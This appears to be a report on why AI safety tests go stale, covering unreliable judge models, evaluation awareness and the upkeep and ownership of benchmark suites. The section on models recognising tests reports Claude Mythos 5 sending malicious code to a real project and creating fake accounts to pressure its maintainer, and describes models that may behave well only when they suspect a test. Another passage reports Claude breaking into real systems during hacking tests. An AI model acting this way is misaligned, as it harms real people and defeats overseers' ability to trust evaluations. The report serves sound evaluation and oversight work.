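The judge model can become unreliable even if nobody changes it, because new models phrase their answers differently from the models people checked it on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did slightly better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject. The paper also cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted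 judges' preferences by up to 98%. A new model that apologises and then complies with a harmful request might therefore pass the test.

This was an unusually hard test. The researchers used only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise. People considered 1,437 of those 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives 78%, apparently with two percentages swapped.) The four judges also dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

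*SARSteer* (2025) reports much closer agreement. Its judge and human reviewers agreed on 454 of 500 answers from models that take spoken input. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison if its replacement makes different errors. The rate of harm that a judge reports is

reported rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

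where *p* is the true rate, *s* is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. With the *SARSteer* judge's error rates, a model that does harm 20% of the time would get a reported rate of 31%. If the replacement judge raised no false alarms but caught only half the harm, as GPT-4.1 roughly did in the simulated office, the same model would get 10%. It would seem three times safer without having changed.

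Judges differ enough for this to matter. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven safety judges label the same answers and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate correlations between judges, even those of the same style, so it reports results under several judges.

### Models that recognise the test

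Evaluation awareness is the hardest cause of staleness to detect, because it can make a test appear to work perfectly. The best recent evidence comes from AISI's investigation of the July incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In the most serious attack, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

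AISI's researchers first recreated the incident in a simulation. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often continued the attack even in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. These models would have passed a safety suite made up of questions.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave for holding back.

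| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
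| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the next exercise were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 6%.

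The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They also much more often raised the possibility that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

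The attack rates can't show whether a newer model has improved or has only learned to spot tests. Suppose a newer model recognises the test in 98% of runs and never attacks in those. If it attacked in 60% of the remaining runs, as Mythos 5 did overall, its total rate would be 1.2%, close to the 1% for Opus 5.

Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test wouldn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, although the question itself may have prompted some of them. Caution could also cause some of the awareness, since a model that stops to consider whether an attack is allowed has more opportunity to wonder whether it is being watched. The newer models' stated reasons don't help much, since a well-behaved model and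 one that suspected a test could both write that the attack was out of scope.

Models can also treat everything around them as simulated, which may make them behave worse than in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be too high. Its system card reports a rate of 12% in a separate set of runs, which suggests that the result also depends on the set-up.

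Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also said that the real people it attacked were simulated, often for poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. Evaluators can therefore still learn from a failed test when a model suspects a simulation, but they learn less from a pass if it suspects a test.

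### Ways to find a stale test

One way to check a suite is to run a model that is known to misbehave. Mythos 5 could serve this purpose for AISI's exercises. If its attack rate over 100 runs fell from 60% before a change to the suite to 40% over 100 runs afterward, the drop would be almost three standard errors, and the team should suspect that the change caused it. Access may be a problem, since Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An open-weight model instructed to misbehave would be easier to keep available. A model that rarely suspects a test can show that the tools and scorer still work, but not that the test would fool a more observant model.

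Planting faults tests the scorer and the team's alarms more directly. Besides keeping a scripted harmful run for every task, a team could disconnect the file server in a copy of the mock office and see whether the suite reports an error or a pass. It could also mix transcripts with known harm into the judge's normal work. If the judge catches all 50 out of 50 such transcripts, the team can be 95% confident that it misses less than 6% of harm of that kind. For tests of dangerous abilities, the equivalent is a reference solution, which would have exposed AISI's unsolvable tasks.

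The labelled transcripts a team keeps to check each new judge need to include difficult cases. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, agreement between the judges rose from 0.23 to 0.81 when the researchers kept only the answers with high-confidence labels, so a set of easy transcripts could make very different judges look interchangeable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with JudgeStressTest, a collection of answers that judges tend to get wrong.

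Incidents after release can reveal harms that no test covered. After each one, the maintainers should ask which of their tests should have predicted it and what results those tests gave. They can also search old transcripts for similar behaviour, as AISI did with about 40,000 transcripts, according to iTnews.

Such searches can miss things too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The search had overlooked some transcripts from runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. A few months without a known incident is therefore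 weak evidence that a suite is working.

Like unpublished anchors, a hidden set of tasks can reveal training on the public ones. If a model passes 95% of 200 public tasks but 80% of 200 hidden tasks of the same difficulty, the gap is more than four standard errors. But *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests that models may also gain from familiarity with a suite's format, without having seen any of its tasks. That would raise both scores. A model that recognises the public tasks as tests will probably also recognise hidden tasks set in the same mock office. Hidden sets also become less reliable with use, because every run on a developer's servers exposes the prompts to the developer.

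These checks suit different schedules:

| Check | Main blind spot | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults and scripted harmful runs | Kinds of harm nobody has scripted | Every night, and after every edit |
| Old transcripts with human labels | New styles of answer | Before each change of judge, and weekly if the provider can update it unannounced |
| Review of incidents | Harm nobody has reported | As soon as an incident becomes known |
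| Model known to misbehave | Models that recognise the test | With each new version of the suite |
| Hidden set | Familiar formats, recognised tests | With each major model |
| Fresh attackers and new human labels | Whatever the people involved don't think of | At a scheduled review, before an important release |

Tools can break and judges can change on any day, so they need constant checking, most of which software can do. Attack collections become less effective more gradually, and testing them takes skilled people, so a review once or twice a year and before major releases makes more sense. Evaluation awareness needs both constant monitoring and periodic review, because software can count how often each new model mentions a test, but people have to decide whether the environment is still convincing.

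Repairing tests only when they break works for interface tests because an error shows when a repair is needed. Safety tests can go stale without producing an error, so safety teams have to schedule checks for silent failures even when every test is passing.

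## Who owns a suite and who pays for its upkeep

Scheduled checks cost money even when they find nothing wrong, so someone has to be willing to pay for them. Saab owned both the air-traffic program and its tests, so the company that spent time repairing the tests also benefited from any time the upkeep saved.

Saab still let its automated suite decay until it no longer ran. As Alégroth and colleagues explain, the company did most of its testing by hand, using a rigorous process it needed to comply with RTCA DO-278, a quality standard. It had written manual test specifications for version 2.0 of the program, while the automated scripts still followed those for version 1.0. Saab owned both sets of tests but maintained only the one it had to use.

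Even the financial incentive to repair a shared AI suite is weak. Suppose a proper repair takes 10 hours, while each of 20 laboratories can patch its own copy in two. One shared repair would save 30 hours overall, but each laboratory would spend less time patching its own copy than making the shared repair. Many OSWorld users patched their own copies and never reported the faults.

The possible owners of a suite also differ in what they can see and what they stand to gain:

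| Owner | What it can see | What it gains from upkeep | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group | Released models, and faults that users report | Citations, and a working suite for later papers | A new suite may bring more credit than repairs to an old one |
| Volunteer repository | Faults across many suites, but seldom unreleased models | Experience, and a tool its contributors can use | Adding a suite is more attractive than maintaining one |
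| Model developer | Coming models, user logs and internal incidents | Earlier warning of failures | It grades its own product, and a stale test may flatter it |
| Paid evaluator | Unreleased models, as far as the client allows | Fees and a reputation for finding problems | The client may prefer a milder evaluator |
| Government institute | Some unreleased models, and threats known to security agencies | Better grounds for policy | It may rely on developers for access, or want to protect a national industry |

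A developer can best tell when a test is stale, but it also has the strongest reason not to replace a test that its model passes. A university group gains nothing from a lenient test of somebody else's model, though it may not find out that the test has become lenient.

### Why published suites go without updates

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. Overall, the interviewees attributed this to the time and money that updates take and the lack of incentives.

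One developer had intended to keep improving a benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that was hard to get. That developer had already held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to help experts agree on what counted as harm, and a serious update might require repeating much of that work.

The fifth developer did update their datasets regularly. They assumed models would soon learn any published prompt, so they estimated an expiry date for each dataset and treated development as a recurring cost.

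Interviewees in industry described a different practice inside companies, where evaluations draw on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. One called these evaluations "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts", yet had not updated their own published benchmark, so lack of skill or awareness can't fully explain why published benchmarks go unrevised. A company has a reason to revise its internal tests because it uses them to make decisions, and its logs can show what those tests miss. The author of a published benchmark may lack both the reason and the information to revise it.

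Five interviews can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks and social media, and four of the five worked in industry at the time. Outsiders also can't check how well the internal evaluations work, because companies rarely share them.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) examined 56 medical benchmarks for language models and found that 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. Setting up a page for fault reports takes little work and could bring in some of the missing feedback, but someone has to answer the reports. The paper recommends that host institutions commit long-term funding and technical staff.

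Authors do have some incentive to keep their code running. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks released between late 2022 and late 2024, covering jailbreaks, hostile instructions planted in a model's input, and false statements by models. Two researchers independently tried to run the available code, giving up if it still didn't work after four hours. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification.

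Benchmarks with ready-to-run code received citations at a higher rate (p = 0.004), while those whose code needed changes had no such advantage. Well-known authors also received more citations, but cleaner code made no difference. The correlation doesn't prove that working code attracts citations, since a well-organised group may write both better code and better papers. Citations for working code also wouldn't encourage anyone to replace old prompts, because a suite can run perfectly after every model has memorised it.

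Some of the broken benchmarks used OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version. When version 1.0 changed how programs call the library, users had to fix the benchmark code themselves. Chu and colleagues point out that different fixes may produce different results under the same benchmark's name. A central repair would prevent this, but someone would have to keep making such repairs after the benchmark's paper came out.

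Academic publishing can also shorten a suite's useful life. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which introduces the BenchRisk scoring system, notes that conferences strongly encourage researchers to publish their test data so that others can reproduce the results. Keeping the data confidential would protect it from contamination, but a university group would then have to run the tests for everyone who wants a score, adding to the upkeep it already struggles to fund.

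### Unchanged and neglected repositories

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and classifies 137 of their GitHub repositories (70%) as stale, along with 96 Hugging Face datasets. The paper doesn't define "stale", so the label could mean unchanged for six months or for three years. The threshold matters because benchmark releases peaked in 2023, and a short one would include most projects that their authors considered finished.

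A repository may go unchanged for reasons other than neglect. A list of prompts with all its software pinned may work for years without an edit, and people who favour fixed versions would leave it alone on purpose. The team may also have moved to a successor. Conversely, a repository can look active when the only recent change was a spelling correction in its instructions.

Some neglected suites may not be worth maintaining. *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 safety datasets, found that developers' release reports and popular benchmarks use only a small fraction of them. A count of stale repositories would be more useful if it gave more weight to suites that people rely on. Solanke notes that AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, has more than 2,600 citations. An error there could affect far more research than one in a rarely used dataset.

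ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding, shows why a count of recent updates can miss a loss of coverage. Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks. The repository for Flames had last changed in December 2023, and the one for SuperCLUE-Safety in January 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, still published results from its own benchmark every quarter. Its first release had covered many risks, including whether models sought power, but the one for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods.

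The SuperCLUE group had meanwhile updated its other benchmarks about once a week. It evidently had the staff and procedures to maintain a suite, but had not used them for its safety benchmark. Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, partly because developers can run some of these tests themselves.

If maintainers published the date of a suite's last successful check, readers could more easily tell whether an unchanged suite is still maintained. Unanswered fault reports or a reference solution that no longer works would be better evidence of neglect than the date of the last edit.

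### How Inspect Evals ran short of staff

The maintainers of Inspect Evals have to look after many other people's suites at once. The library began as a joint project of AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact. Arcadia Impact managed it and set out its finances in an appeal for donations in autumn 2025. The library then had more than 90 evaluations, and its users included METR, the research organisation RAND, and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

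AISI had paid for the work under contract since January 2025. Arcadia asked AISI to increase the team from 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax reduced it to 1.2. With a 40-hour week, that left about half an hour per evaluation each week, and the team also had to review new contributions and manage the project.

The team aimed to give a first response to proposed code changes within three days and follow-up responses within 24 hours. It also aimed to respond to fault reports within three days, usually with a fix. Past data suggested that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering work, presumably per week, but the team expected to have fewer than 45.

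Staff at government institutes told Arcadia about evaluations that crashed, badly configured tools, and models that cheated without anyone noticing. Users didn't fully trust the library, so they were already doing some of the missing work themselves by running their own checks, often repeating one another's work. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a software package that some evaluations used, those evaluations stopped working. Arcadia warned that other updates could change how an evaluation worked without causing an error, which would be harder to notice.

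Private donors gave Arcadia the $50,000 it requested to bring the team up to about three full-time staff from September to November. With £53,000 from AISI, this brought the budget to about £90,000, or £1,000 per evaluation for three months. The donors were in effect subsidising tests that two governments used. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

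The library's way of recruiting help may have added to the problem. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week groups of volunteers who add newly published evaluations and learn how to write them. This is a good way to expand a library, but each evaluation needs maintenance long after the group ends, and by May 2026 the library had more than 120 evaluations.

### The move to a register

On 8 May 2026, the Inspect Evals library stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file giving its location. The library's *About the Register* attributes the decision to two conflicts that became harder to manage as the library grew.

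The first tradeoff is between stability and ease of use. To keep results reproducible, maintainers should pin the version of every software library an evaluation uses. But suppose one evaluation works only with version 3 of a library and another only with version 4. A single Python installation can normally hold only one version, so a package that pins both won't install. If the maintainers pin neither, the next update may break an evaluation or change its scores. They could put each evaluation in its own container, but that would make the collection harder to use and develop.

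The November 2026 release still has a small example in SciKnowEval, a capability suite about science. It doesn't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because the library installs one of its dependencies only on older versions. Anyone who wants to run the whole collection therefore has to use an older version of Python.

The second conflict is that users want reliable evaluations, but checking every submission thoroughly takes so long that it discourages contributors. Under the new system, most checks give users information without preventing a listing. An AI agent can still block a submission under the Inspect Evals register's user guide if the code doesn't run, doesn't match its description or has a security problem. Contributors can appeal, and a maintainer can overrule the agent.

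Users install each new evaluation separately, so an update to one can no longer break another. But the register leaves upkeep to the original authors, and four of the five developers Carnegie Mellon interviewed had done none. The central team can still repair the older evaluations directly. A newly listed one that breaks may have to wait for an author who has moved on to other work.

An evaluation that passes its checks when it is listed may also have stopped working six months later. Rerunning the automatic checks every month and showing the date and result beside each listing would help users without making the central team responsible for every repair. The maintainers are considering further quality checks, including a score or checklist for each evaluation.

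Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the Inspect Evals library. According to the project, only contributors approved in advance may submit code changes, though other users can report faults. Reviewing fewer changes saves staff time, but it also means fewer people can make repairs.

The harness has other owners. UK AISI's *Inspect* names AISI and Meridian Labs as its developers. Meridian based two related software packages partly on the work of an independent contributor. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, that contributor was seeking $10,000 for another month's work until long-term funding arrived. A single safety score can therefore depend on an academic's tasks, a nonprofit's register, a government's harness and a company's judge model. If the score changes unexpectedly, each owner may reasonably think another is at fault.

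### Consortium and government ownership

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, is trying to provide permanent upkeep for the suite. Contractors wrote the 24,000 prompts in the first full version, and some of these are held in reserve to replace prompts that go stale. In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) described a system that will replace prompts when measurements show, for example, that they no longer distinguish between models. It will then check whether the remaining set still covers all 12 categories of harm and order new prompts to fill any gaps.

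MLCommons will also let its staff, volunteers from member organisations, members of the public and paid specialists write prompts once they qualify. This should produce more varied prompts, and produce them faster, than a few contractors could. But a volunteer from a company that develops models might help write the test used to grade its models. MLCommons could reduce this risk by showing volunteers only their own prompts and keeping them out of decisions about which prompts to use.

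The consortium also has agreements that allow it to send harmful prompts to companies' models without triggering the companies' defences against abuse. An academic group might have its account blocked halfway through a test. These agreements make regular testing possible, but they also make AILuminate depend on the cooperation of the companies it grades.

MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 on BenchRisk's measure of how well a suite resists ageing, while the median for the 26 benchmarks assessed was 5. The score reflects the precautions a suite's owners have taken. BenchRisk's developers compared such scores with how results had changed over time, but they had suitable data for only seven benchmarks, too few to tell whether the precautions work.

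Governments can run hidden tests too. In summer 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme initially covers image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, so it tests capability rather than safety. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) reports that NIST plans four phases followed by continuous expansion, and that participation will be voluntary throughout. A similar programme for safety would avoid the conflict of interest when a company grades itself. It would still need a dependable budget, and even the US school assessment did not always have one.

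### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice of July 2025 as a voluntary guide to meeting such requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

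The Code requires signatories to keep their methods current, using the "state of the art" as the standard. In the safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories accept that they will often need measures at least that advanced, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk, and that evaluation continues throughout a model's life. A company that relied on a test everyone knew to be obsolete would struggle to argue that it had met this standard. But experts may disagree about when a test becomes obsolete, and "state of the art" is harder to enforce than a deadline.

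An appendix on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do, is more specific. It requires signatories to use methods that match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, for example by adjusting its tools, instructions and computing budget. If attackers start using better agent software, a company may therefore have to update its harness even if its tasks still work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the appendix with the practice of eight developers.

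According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company also has to feed information gathered after release back into its risk analysis. The Carnegie Mellon interviews describe internal evaluations adapting in a similar way. The Code provides for independent outside evaluators, who may notice problems that a company has reason to overlook.

These duties fall on companies that provide models, not on the owners of the suites those companies use. A company could meet them by writing a better private suite and abandoning a public one. The academics who built the public suite would have no duty to repair it and no right to payment if they did. Such rules may increase demand for current suites without funding the upkeep of shared ones.

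*Deprecating Benchmarks* suggests using compliance rules to discourage developers from relying on retired suites, and argues that barring models tested on such suites from the market could speed up retirement. Such a ban would give developers a strong reason to fund replacements, but also a reason to lobby against retiring a suite just before a release. Whoever maintained the list of retired suites would therefore need to be independent of developers.

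### American guidance and developers' own frameworks

NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The guide is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and its three main sections cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Such advice may help these staff avoid an outdated suite, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for maintaining the suite.

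The draft also concentrates on capabilities. Princeton researchers, in a comment urging NIST to widen the scope, quote its introduction as acknowledging that many of the practices also apply to other properties of models. A best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, and how to build evaluations. Its advice therefore does not cover attack collections or simulated offices, which need some of the most frequent upkeep.

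Developers write their own safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and control dangerous capabilities. Signatories to the EU Code commit to updating them. METR (2025) offers a model framework, based partly on the Code, with sections on what should trigger a reassessment, what it should cover and how to record changes. An earlier version also included standards for choosing suitable evaluations and for retesting after a material change.

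A company can update its framework without updating the tests it uses. A new edition might add one category of risk while still relying on a three-year-old suite to test for another. If the framework listed each suite's version and the date it was last validated, readers could see when this had happened, and a reassessment could cover the tests as well as the policy.

### What outside evaluators can check

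The outside evaluators that the EU Code provides for could compare a developer's tests with upcoming models and internal incidents, if the developer gave them enough access. Someone who writes a public suite normally can't do this. Outside evaluators also have less reason than the developer to defend a test that gives a flattering result. But if their contract covers only one kind of risk, they may never see the tests for other risks. They also need the developer's cooperation to continue the work, so some of the conflict of interest remains.

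An evaluator who only confirms that a company ran its safety tests could approve a suite that no longer detects harm. To check the suite itself, the evaluator could plant known faults in a sample of tests and see whether the company's procedures find them.
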